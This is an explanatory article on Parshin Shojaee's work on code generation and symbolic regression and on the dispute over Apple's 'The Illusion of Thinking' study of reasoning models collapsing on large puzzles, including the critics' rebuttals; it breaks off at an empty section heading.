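# Parshin Shojaee and Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking": the dispute over the limits of reasoning models

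## Parshin Shojaee's research on code, equations and reasoning

Parshin Shojaee is a computer scientist who studies how language models write code, discover equations and reason. She is joint first author of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper on how reasoning models fail at large puzzles. She wrote it with five Apple researchers while interning at the company. The paper drew wide press coverage and started a long dispute over what its experiments measured. In most of her other work, Shojaee studies how much a language model can achieve when a separate program checks its output and the result guides what the model writes.

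Shojaee earned a bachelor's degree at Sharif University of Technology and a master's in operations research at Virginia Tech, where she then began a PhD in computer science under Chandan Reddy. She calls herself a final-year PhD student on her undated website, and Virginia Tech also lists her as a student.

### Terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train a model on large amounts of existing text, adjusting its numerical weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. They can then train it further with reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score answers but no example answers to imitate. The model writes a whole answer, a scoring rule assigns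 it a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

*The Illusion of Thinking* is about reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text) before they answer. Shojaee's earlier papers used simpler models.

Data contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers, so the test cannot separate skill from memory. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that explains a set of data, rather than only a numerical fit. Given measurements of a swinging weight, for instance, a symbolic regression program should return an equation that a physicist can read and apply to moments that nobody measured.

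An external checker is a program outside the model, such as a compiler or a data-fitting routine, that scores what the model produces.

### Training on compiler results: PPOCoder

Code models of the early 2020s often wrote programs that did not run. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put this down to training: the models had learned to match the tokens of existing code, and a program can match nearly all of them and still fail to compile. Their remedy, PPOCoder, takes an existing code model and trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for each task, and each program receives a reward with four parts:

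- **Compiler or unit-test result.** A program earns +1 if it passes every unit test (an automatic check of its output), −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes while running and −1 if it does not compile. Where a task has no unit tests, the program earns +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise.
- **Syntax match.** PPOCoder parses the program and a correct reference program into trees that represent their grammatical structure, and adds the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the model's program.
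- **Data-flow match.** The same comparison covers the links through which one variable gets its value from another.
- **Drift penalty.** At every token, PPOCoder subtracts an amount that grows with the gap between the log-probabilities that the current model and the original model assign.

The compiler returns only a single number after the model generates the last token, so the authors added the two matching scores to give it more guidance. The drift penalty discourages the model from abandoning what it learned earlier and writing short, empty programs that always compile.

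A second network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a program. The difference between the actual and expected reward determines which token choices become more likely. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how much one update can change the model.

Shojaee and colleagues masked the last 25 tokens of Python functions and had a small model, CodeT5, fill them in. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14% before the extra training to 97.68% after it. Exact matches with the original code barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%, so the model had not resorted to trivial code, but it had not become better at reproducing what the programmer wrote either. In translation between six programming languages, the share of output that compiled rose by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the language.

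Writing code that solves a problem is harder than writing code that compiles. On APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems with unit tests, a larger version of CodeT5 solved 1.30% of the test problems at the first attempt before PPOCoder training and 1.74% after it. When the model had five attempts, PPOCoder roughly doubled the share solved, from 1.72% to 3.56%.

The paper also contains an early sign of Shojaee's interest in memorization. Shojaee and colleagues tested their APPS-trained model, without further training, on 974 short problems from another collection. With 80 attempts per problem, it solved 68.2% of them, against 63% for CodeRL, a rival method that limits drift by continuing to train on token matching. They suspect that token matching led CodeRL to memorize APPS, but the two methods also use different reinforcement learning algorithms, which they name as another possible cause.

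### Tree search over formulas: TPSR

PPOCoder uses its checker during training. *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a checker while the model generates equations, without changing the model's weights.

They started from a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that other researchers had trained on pairs of artificial data sets and formulas. It takes in a table of numbers and writes a formula token by token. Like the code models, it had learned to match tokens, and nothing during writing indicated how well the growing formula would fit the data. The authors' method, TPSR, adds Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique familiar from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is an unfinished formula and each branch a possible next token. One round of the search has four steps:

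1. **Selection.** The search follows branches that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for branches that the transformer rates as likely and that the search has seldom visited.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new token, drawn from the few that the transformer rates most likely. This avoids most formulas that break the rules of notation.
3. **Evaluation.** The transformer completes the formula, an optimizer fits its constants, and TPSR computes the reward.
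4. **Backpropagation.** The reward travels back up the tree, and each branch keeps the highest reward found below it.

After a few rounds TPSR fixes the next token and starts again from there. The reward is

r = 1 / (1 + NMSE) + λ · exp(−l / L)

where NMSE is the normalized mean squared error, l is the length of the formula, L is the greatest length that the model allows and λ sets the price of complexity. A perfect fit earns 1 from the error term. Simplicity can add at most λ.

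On 14 problems about dynamical systems, raising λ gave shorter formulas but fewer near-perfect fits. The transformer alone reached a near-perfect fit on 35.7% of the problems, with formulas averaging about 50 symbols. TPSR reached 92.8% with 83 symbols at λ = 0, 78.5% with 56 symbols at λ = 0.1, and 57.1% with 43 symbols at λ = 1. The long formulas also lost accuracy on data far outside the range used for fitting, a usual sign of overfitting. Shojaee and colleagues recommend setting λ to 0.1.

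TPSR still did better than the plain transformer when both could generate the same number of complete formulas, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

### Equations as programs: LLM-SR

The transformer in TPSR learned only from artificial formulas. General language models also learn from textbooks and research papers, and Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) aimed to use that knowledge in *LLM-SR*. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

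One of their test problems is an oscillator, an object that moves back and forth under several forces. The task is to find the formula for its acceleration from the time t, the position x and the velocity v. The hidden answer is

acceleration = F sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δx exp(γx)

with fixed numbers in place of F and the Greek letters. The authors invented this combination so that no textbook would contain it, although each part resembles something that occurs in physics.

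LLM-SR begins with a prompt that describes the problem and the variables in words, shows the code that will score the answer, and gives a simple linear function as an example. The language model replies with a short Python function that leaves the constants as free parameters. A candidate might compute p₀ sin(p₁t) − p₂v³ − p₃x, where the p's are the parameters. A standard optimizer then fits the parameters to the data, and LLM-SR scores the function by its squared error. It discards functions that crash or take too long.

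LLM-SR stores good candidates in separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out every other idea. A new function enters a population only if it beats the best one there. For the next prompt, LLM-SR draws two stored functions as examples, favoring accurate and short ones, and the language model writes four new candidates. The authors ran about 2,500 of these rounds. They gave the conventional methods more than two million iterations each, although an iteration of LLM-SR takes more computation because it calls a language model.

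The table gives the normalized errors for this oscillator. PySR and uDSR were the strongest conventional methods in the comparison.

| Method | Error inside the range of the data | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | 0.000000212 | 0.0000381 |
| LLM-SR with Mixtral | 0.0030 | 0.0291 |
| PySR | 0.0002 | 0.0098 |
| uDSR | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |

With GPT-3.5, LLM-SR's error outside the range was about 40 times smaller than that of uDSR, the next-best method. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, LLM-SR lost to PySR on both measures. Both versions beat the conventional methods on the other three problems (a different oscillator, bacterial growth and the stretching of aluminium), but the Mixtral result here contradicts the authors' claim that both did so consistently.

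They also removed parts of LLM-SR to see what each contributed. When the language model had to write the constants itself, the error inside the range rose to 0.378. When it produced candidates without feedback from earlier rounds, the error was 0.101, nearly half a million times that of the full method. Removing the description of the physics also raised the error considerably. The model's knowledge was useful, but it needed the optimizer and the feedback loop to get near the right equation.

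This division of labour has since become common. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) groups LLM-SR with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them.

### Blocking recall: LLM-SRBench

LLM-SR also exposed a problem with the field's standard test, a collection of formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. LLM-SR reached low errors on these formulas in fewer than 20 rounds, which the researchers took as a sign that the language models were reciting them from memory. Four invented problems were too few to replace the collection, so Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a two-part set of 239 problems in *LLM-SRBench*.

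LSR-Transform has 111 problems that present known formulas in unfamiliar forms. To make each one, the authors took a Feynman formula, chose one of its input variables and solved for it, much as one can turn E = ½mv² into v = √(2E/m). They kept the results no more complex than the originals and dropped any that a language model could answer without seeing data. They were motivated partly by earlier evidence that models do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar problems, including evidence from GSM-Symbolic, a study by Apple researchers.

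LSR-Synth has 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The equation in each problem combines standard terms with invented ones. For example, a model of a chemical reaction might contain the standard term −kA², where A is a concentration, and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to propose the terms and assess whether the combination was new. They then used a numerical solver to confirm that the equation had a solution, and two experts reviewed its plausibility.

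The benchmark has two main measures. Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems for which a method finds the right formula, ignoring the values of the constants. GPT-4o judged whether the formulas matched, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled cases. Numeric accuracy is the share of problems for which every prediction falls within a set margin of the true value, which was 10% in the original paper.

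At publication, the best symbolic accuracy was 31.5%, achieved by LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini on LSR-Transform. For LSR-Synth, the authors report 28.1% in their introduction, but the only score that figure matches is one method's result on the 25 materials problems. Across all four fields, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini did best, at about 13.5% when fields are weighted by their number of problems. Language models that received the description but no data solved very few problems, at most 7.2% of LSR-Transform, so the defence against recall largely worked.

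Numeric accuracy on LSR-Transform has risen from 50.5% at publication to 80.2%, according to *InsightSR* (2026). At a stricter 1% tolerance, the method in *L2G-SR* (2026) outperforms LLM-SR and the other systems in its comparison on LSR-Transform and in all four fields of LSR-Synth. Finding the right formula remains harder, and even the best methods recover it exactly for only a minority of the benchmark's problems, according to *Think like a Scientist* (2026).

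A program with no language model has the highest symbolic accuracy on LSR-Synth. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a simple search a fixed list of at most 60 terms per problem: powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and products of variables. The search adds whichever term lowers the error most, refits all the constants and repeats this up to five times. It has no information about what the variables mean. It found the right formula for 19.8% of the problems and predicted within 1% on 77.7%.

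*SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) describes the strongest language-model system in Yao and colleagues' comparison, an agent that writes code to analyse the data before it proposes an equation. The agent reached 7.8% and 63.6%. Adding a language model's suggestions to the fixed list made little difference, except when Yao and colleagues cut the list down to polynomials. They conclude that LSR-Synth tests whether a method can fit formulas that nobody has published, but that a high score is no evidence that a language model's scientific knowledge produced it, because familiar building blocks are enough for most of the problems.

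Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports 12.7% symbolic accuracy on LSR-Synth for its own method and about 5% for LLM-SR, well below LLM-SR's 2025 score, but the language models and the judge had both changed. *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) notes that published systems often discard the worst 5% of test points on each problem when measuring numeric accuracy. Many of the 2026 results also come from small models, such as the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones behind *L2G-SR*, so they don't show the limits of the strongest current models. Even so, studies repeatedly find a gap between fitting the numbers and finding the formula.

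### Language models in research projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists Shojaee as a project contributor among dozens of authors. The team wrote or collected 1,125 questions from 43 kinds of research task in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and then ran models through eight small research projects. In each project, the model proposes a hypothesis, a simulator or other program tests it, and the model receives the result.

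On the questions, the best model in each field scored between 60% and 75%. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions that aren't set in a research context. Reasoning helped. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generally outscored DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same base model. On one task, judging whether a molecule meets a standard rule for oral drugs, accuracy rose from 65% to 100% with reasoning.

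Increasing the reasoning effort helped less. Raising GPT-5's effort from medium to high changed its scores in biology, materials science and physics by at most two points, though its chemistry score rose from 53% to 60%. The leading models also tended to fail on the same questions, which the authors attribute to similar training data. But GPT-5-pro, a far more expensive version, correctly answered nine of the hardest questions that every other model got wrong. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so this pattern may not hold for later ones.

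Symbolic regression was one of the eight projects. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving their equations over hundreds of rounds and ended with lower errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of GPT-5 without reasoning. The language models clearly beat PySR, especially outside the range of the data. Yao and colleagues later beat PySR too, on different problems, using a fixed list of terms and no language model, which limits what can be concluded from the language models' advantage.

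A model's accuracy on questions did not reliably predict its success in a project. No model was good at predicting the properties of transition metal complexes, which are compounds built around a metal atom. Yet three of them found the best candidate among 1.37 million within 100 proposals, because a program scored each proposal and they could use the scores to see which changes were working. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about single steps in the synthesis of molecules, but when the models had to chain steps into a complete route, they often produced invalid molecules or reactions and did no better than conventional planning software.

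## The authors' case that reasoning models collapse

### From mathematics exams to puzzles

In early 2025, developers judged reasoning models mainly by their final answers on mathematics and coding tests. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) doubted that such tests could separate reasoning from memory. They compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on three sets of mathematics problems, allowing both the same total number of tokens. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 edition of AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition.

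Reasoning might have helped more on the newer problems because they were harder, or because the models had seen fewer of them in training. Contestants averaged 5.89 and 5.45 points in the two sittings of 2024, and 6.16 and 6.24 in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 exam was not harder. The models nevertheless did worse on it, which the authors took as a possible sign of data contamination. This evidence is weak, because the human averages differ by less than a point and different students sat the exam each year. It is therefore hard to tell difficulty from contamination on tests of this kind.

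With puzzles, the authors could set the difficulty by changing the problem size N (the number of pieces) while keeping the rules the same, and a program could check every move. They also expected puzzles to avoid contamination, but this is only partly true because Tower of Hanoi, one of the four they chose, is a standard exercise in programming courses.

### The four puzzles

| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves |
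|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Pairs of an actor and an agent | 5 for N = 2 and 11 for N = 3, with roughly linear growth |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly linear growth |

**Tower of Hanoi** starts with N disks on the first of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to bring them all to the third peg, moving only the top disk of a peg each time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt contained this seven-move solution for three disks, with disk 1 the smallest and the pegs numbered 0 to 2:

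| Move | Disk | From peg | To peg | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The largest disk can go to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle one. The solver therefore moves the smaller disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095.

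**Checker Jumping** uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The two groups must swap places. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, either by sliding into the empty square or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. Each of the 2N checkers must travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1). Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps. Each jump covers two squares in one move, so the number of moves is 2N(N + 1) − N^2, or (N + 1)^2 − 1.

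In **River Crossing**, N actors and their N agents must cross a river. An actor may not be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat cannot travel empty. It holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more pairs.

**Blocks World** starts with N blocks in two stacks and an empty space for a third. The solver moves one top block at a time and must build a single stack that interleaves the blocks from the two original stacks. With four blocks, for example, one stack might hold A and B and the other C and D, and the final stack must be D, B, C, A (all listed from the bottom up).

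### Models, scoring and equal compute

The main comparisons used two pairs of models. The first was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, which the authors call thinking and non-thinking. The second was DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3. The authors chose these pairs because they could read the models' chains of thought. Some experiments added OpenAI's o3-mini, at medium and high reasoning effort, and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. All these models date from early 2025 or shortly before, and the results apply to that generation.

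The authors collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and analysed those that followed the requested format. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program extracted the moves from each answer, and a simulator played them out one by one. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, though it did not have to be the shortest solution. A ten-disk answer with a single illegal move near the end therefore scored the same as one that failed immediately.

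A reasoning model usually writes far more text per answer than an ordinary one, so comparing single answers gives it more computation. To correct for this, the authors also used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens on one answer and an ordinary model uses 2,000, the ordinary model can make ten attempts with the same compute. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the ordinary model has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer. If each attempt has no chance of success, extra attempts do not help.

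This measure suits puzzles, where a simulator can pick out the correct answer. It overstates how useful the ordinary model is in everyday use, where a person may get ten conflicting answers and have no way to choose between them.

### Results by puzzle size

Shojaee and colleagues found three patterns, which they call regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even with equal compute. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or nearly zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at larger sizes. The paper's abstract calls this drop "accuracy collapse".

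The size at which this happened differed greatly between puzzles. Claude with thinking solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models still succeeded more than half the time when the puzzle needed about 100 moves, or six to seven disks. Their accuracy collapsed from about eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. On Blocks World, the authors place the complete collapse of both kinds of model at 30 or more blocks.

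Claude with thinking failed much earlier on River Crossing, at three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. The number of moves therefore does not predict which puzzles a model can solve, and neither does the number of possible positions. Six people and a boat can be arranged in at most 128 ways across two banks, while eight disks have 6,561 legal arrangements on three pegs.

The authors suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had little chance to learn them. They did not check this against any training data. With three pairs, the puzzle is the medieval "jealous husbands" problem with the characters renamed, and reference works print its 11-trip solution. If the models had seen that solution, they did not apply it to the version with actors and agents. The authors now use problem size mostly to track a model's performance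 within one puzzle, and they don't treat the number of moves as a measure of difficulty across puzzles.

### Thinking tokens fall near the collapse

The authors measured reasoning effort by counting "thinking tokens", the tokens in a model's chain of thought. OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's chain of thought, but researchers can still count the tokens in it.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the chains got shorter, even though the puzzles were harder and the models were well below their length limits. The current version of the paper, dated 20 November 2025, reports this pattern for most of the experiments with R1, Claude and o3-mini. An earlier version described it as consistent across all three.

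Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how well these models can adjust their effort to a problem. The models stopped early as accuracy fell. If their reasoning chains had kept growing, they might only have needed more tokens. But token counts don't show why a model stopped, and the authors do not identify a mechanism.

### Correct and incorrect solutions in the chain of thought

The prompts told the models to write out the full list of moves whenever they considered a solution. This let the authors extract every candidate from Claude's chains of thought, run it through the simulator and record how far into the chain it appeared.

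On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to explore wrong solutions first and find correct ones later. On large puzzles, it found no correct solutions.

A closer analysis of Tower of Hanoi divided each chain into segments and measured the accuracy of the candidates in each. With one to four disks, accuracy fell or fluctuated as the chain went on. With five to seven it rose somewhat, and with eight or more it stayed close to zero. (An earlier version put the first boundary after three disks.)

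The method exaggerates the pattern on small puzzles because the authors kept only the first copy of any list of moves that appeared more than once in a chain. If a model finds the right answer and then repeats it five times while checking, only the first copy counts. Any later candidate that counts must differ from that answer, and on a small puzzle most different answers are wrong.

In one example of this repetition from the paper, Claude immediately solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves, then went over the same solution six more times. Some of the extra reasoning served a purpose, since Claude also noted that the description of the goal seemed to be missing a disk number and worked out what it must have meant.

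In another example, from River Crossing with two pairs, Claude rejected several legal moves as violations. It then missed a real violation on the third trip of its final answer, which left an actor with the wrong agent, and described the solution as meeting every requirement. This failure is harder to excuse than the previous one because the standard prompt for this puzzle includes a correct five-trip solution for exactly two pairs, which Claude could have copied.

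### First failure moves

One bad move makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy alone does not show how far a model got. The authors therefore recorded the first failure move, which is the position of the first illegal or wrong move in a proposed solution.

| Puzzle | Moves needed | Typical first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | Around move 50 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | Around move 100 |
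| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | As early as move 4 |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. The authors argue that a model with a reliable method should not make mistakes earlier just because the puzzle has more disks.

The mathematics of the puzzle supports them. To move 12 disks to the third peg, a solver must first move 11 to the middle peg, which requires first moving 10 to the third. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are therefore the same as the whole 10-disk solution. A model that can write 100 correct moves for 10 disks has shown that it can write the first 100 for 12. Still, the authors say only that models "sometimes" failed earlier on larger towers, and random slips would also make some attempts fail early.

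On average, the reasoning models got further than their ordinary counterparts before the first mistake, but their results varied more. On puzzles where both kinds had collapsed, an ordinary model occasionally got further. The authors conclude that the failures do not come simply from too little computation or from the limit on how much text a model can process at once.

### Supplying the algorithm

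A model might fail at a puzzle because it cannot find a method or because it cannot carry one out. To separate these causes, Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm for solving the puzzle to the prompt. They expected this to help, since following an algorithm should take much less computation than finding a solution. Accuracy barely changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

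For Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was a complete recipe. To move n disks from one peg to another, it does the following:

1. If n is 1, move the disk and stop.
2. Otherwise, move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg by the same procedure.
3. Move disk n to the target peg.
4. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto it, again by the same procedure.

The solver never has to choose between moves, but it does have to remember which steps are unfinished, because the procedure keeps calling itself on smaller towers. The prompt included a note to keep track of the top disk on each peg.

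The result is good evidence that these models had trouble executing a long procedure. It is weaker evidence that they could not use an algorithm given to them, because they probably knew this one already. In the two-disk example, Claude wrote out the same recursive method without being given it. Putting an algorithm in the prompt probably changes little if the model already knows it.

The current version of the paper also reports the experiment for Checker Jumping, but there the supplied algorithm is a backtracking search. It tries moving each checker one or two squares, red ones to the right and blue ones to the left, and continues from the resulting position. If no move from a position leads to the goal, it returns to an earlier position and tries a different move. The pseudocode does not define the function that tests a move, apart from a note that moves must follow the rules.

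A solver that works through the board from left to right can get stuck very quickly. With two checkers of each colour, it first slides the inner red checker forward and then slides the other red one up behind it. No legal move remains, so it has to backtrack after only two moves. On larger boards, it has to explore and undo many more false starts.

Following these instructions therefore still requires search, and the authors' assumption that execution should be much easier than discovery does not hold here. A fair counterpart to the Tower of Hanoi test would have given the model a rule that picks the correct checker at every step. Only the Tower of Hanoi result supports the claim that the models fail at execution even when they don't have to search for a method.

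### The authors' limitations and conclusion

The authors state three limitations. Their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and may not represent everyday problems or problems that depend on knowledge. They used most of the closed models through an online interface, so they could not inspect the models' internal workings. Their method also relies on a simulator that can judge every step, which less structured fields lack.

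The age of the models also limits the paper's conclusions. Soon after it appeared, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recounts. The medals do not refute the puzzle results, because an olympiad problem requires a proof rather than hundreds of moves without an error. But they make it risky to generalize from early-2025 models on four puzzles to all reasoning models.

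The paper's conclusions vary in strength. In the introduction, the authors write that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". At the end, they suggest more cautiously that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They do not claim to have proved that such barriers exist, or that language models cannot reason at all. The wording has also softened since the paper first appeared. In the abstract on Apple's website, Shojaee and colleagues raise "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". The current abstract omits "crucial" and "true".

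## The critics' case that the test produced the collapse

Within days of the Apple paper's release, critics argued that length limits, impossible puzzles and a rigid answer format had caused the models' collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning. The best-known version of this argument was originally a joke.

### The joke paper

Alex Lawsen worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker. In June 2025 he had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model write a reply to Apple. The reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), attributes the collapse to "experimental design limitations". The original author line listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic first. The preprint server arXiv does not accept AI programs as authors, so its listing names only Lawsen.

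The comment's author line misled people about who wrote it. Blackman (2025), in *Anthropic fires back*, told readers of the trade site RCR Wireless that Anthropic had answered Apple, and later added a correction and an asterisk in the headline. As late as November, Shin (2025) credited the comment to Anthropic researchers in notes for a machine-learning journal club, and corrected the notes six days later.

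Lawsen explained himself in a post called "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire". A researcher then told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality, and he realised he had "messed up". According to The Decoder, Lawsen described the comment as a joke filled with errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that AI enthusiasts were still citing it as a refutation.

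None of this settles whether the objections are right. Other critics made several of them in earnest.

### Output limits

Opus and Lawsen argue that larger towers needed more than the 64,000 tokens that the Claude and DeepSeek models were allowed. They assume that a model must write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step, at 5 tokens a move, which gives

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)^2 + C

where T is the number of tokens and C covers the rest of the text. From this they calculate a maximum of seven or eight disks, close to where accuracy collapsed.

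The assumption is wrong because the prompt asked for a full list of moves for each solution the model considered, not a new list at every move. The calculation is also wrong. The formula gives about 81,000 tokens for seven disks and about 325,000 for eight, so the maximum would be six. Yet DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved the puzzle with eight disks.

A single list at about 10 tokens a move takes far less space:

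| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

The limit therefore rules out 13 disks or more. It may also rule out 12, because a model that followed the prompt would write the list twice, once in its chain of thought and once in its answer. But the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine disks.

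Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, make a more careful version of the argument. The three work at Pfizer but wrote in a personal capacity. They estimate 8 tokens a move, which also puts the limit at 13 disks. They say this matches the failures Apple reported, but those began about five disks earlier. They add that the chain of thought uses 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before the answer begins, but at 8 tokens a move, a 12-disk list of moves would still fit.

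In the current version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues no longer include towers with more than 12 disks, and they reply that the models were well below their length limits when accuracy collapsed. The arithmetic supports their reply, except perhaps at 12 disks.

### Stopping by choice

A model might stop before writing out the full answer even when it has enough room for it. Opus and Lawsen cite a Twitter user who repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and got the output "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". They conclude that the models understood the solution and chose to cut it short.

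Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made a similar point about the drop in thinking tokens. The Decoder quotes Chan as saying that looking for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps shows good judgment. Khan and colleagues compare the drop to a person giving up on planning thousands of moves in their head, and they criticize Apple for not testing any people.

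This is a plausible account of why the chains of thought got shorter, but it fits the wrong answers less well. A model that only stopped early would leave a partial list of correct moves. In Apple's tests, the typical solution for eight disks had a wrong move at around move 50 of 255. The current version of the paper also counts only answers in the requested format, which should exclude most of those that describe the pattern instead of listing moves. One captured output shows that models sometimes stop on purpose, but it doesn't establish that they usually do. Other researchers later ran a better test by asking for only a few moves at a time.

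### Unsolvable River Crossing puzzles

The critics found a real error in the River Crossing test. Apple used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs. Apple tested such sizes anyway and scored every answer as a failure. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper even describes the three-person boat as the setting for up to five pairs.

Six pairs cannot cross. Whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold complete pairs, because an actor without their own agent would be with someone else's. The first trip that splits the agents takes at most three of them over, so at least three pairs stay behind. Someone must then bring the boat back. If all the agents return, they undo the trip, so one complete pair must return instead, which leaves at least four agents on the starting bank. The boat cannot take four, and if it takes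 a pair, a pair has to come back again. With five pairs, only two stay behind after the first split. One pair returns, and the three remaining agents can then cross together.

Opus and Lawsen say that Apple gave models zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they quote no River Crossing answers to show it. Even an answer that called the puzzle impossible would not be enough to show that the model had recognized an unsolvable problem, because OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible" when Khan and colleagues tested it without tools.

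Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for six or more pairs. They reply that the collapse starts at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 trips, so the impossible cases did not cause it. This reply defends the claim that those particular models failed early well. But the results for larger puzzles had made the collapse look more extensive than the evidence allowed, and River Crossing now supports the claim only at three to five pairs.

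Opus and Lawsen also object to using solution length as a measure of difficulty. They argue that Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but no search, while River Crossing is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The Apple researchers answer that such labels describe how difficulty grows in very large puzzles and are of little use for judging a puzzle with three pairs. They are right, and the NP-hard label does not suit these puzzles anyway. With a three-person boat, only five sizes of the puzzle are solvable, and with a four-person boat, an easy routine works for any number of pairs. One pair stays with the boat, takes another pair over, comes back and repeats. This takes 2N − 3 trips for N pairs, or 37 trips for 20 pairs.

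### What the revision changed

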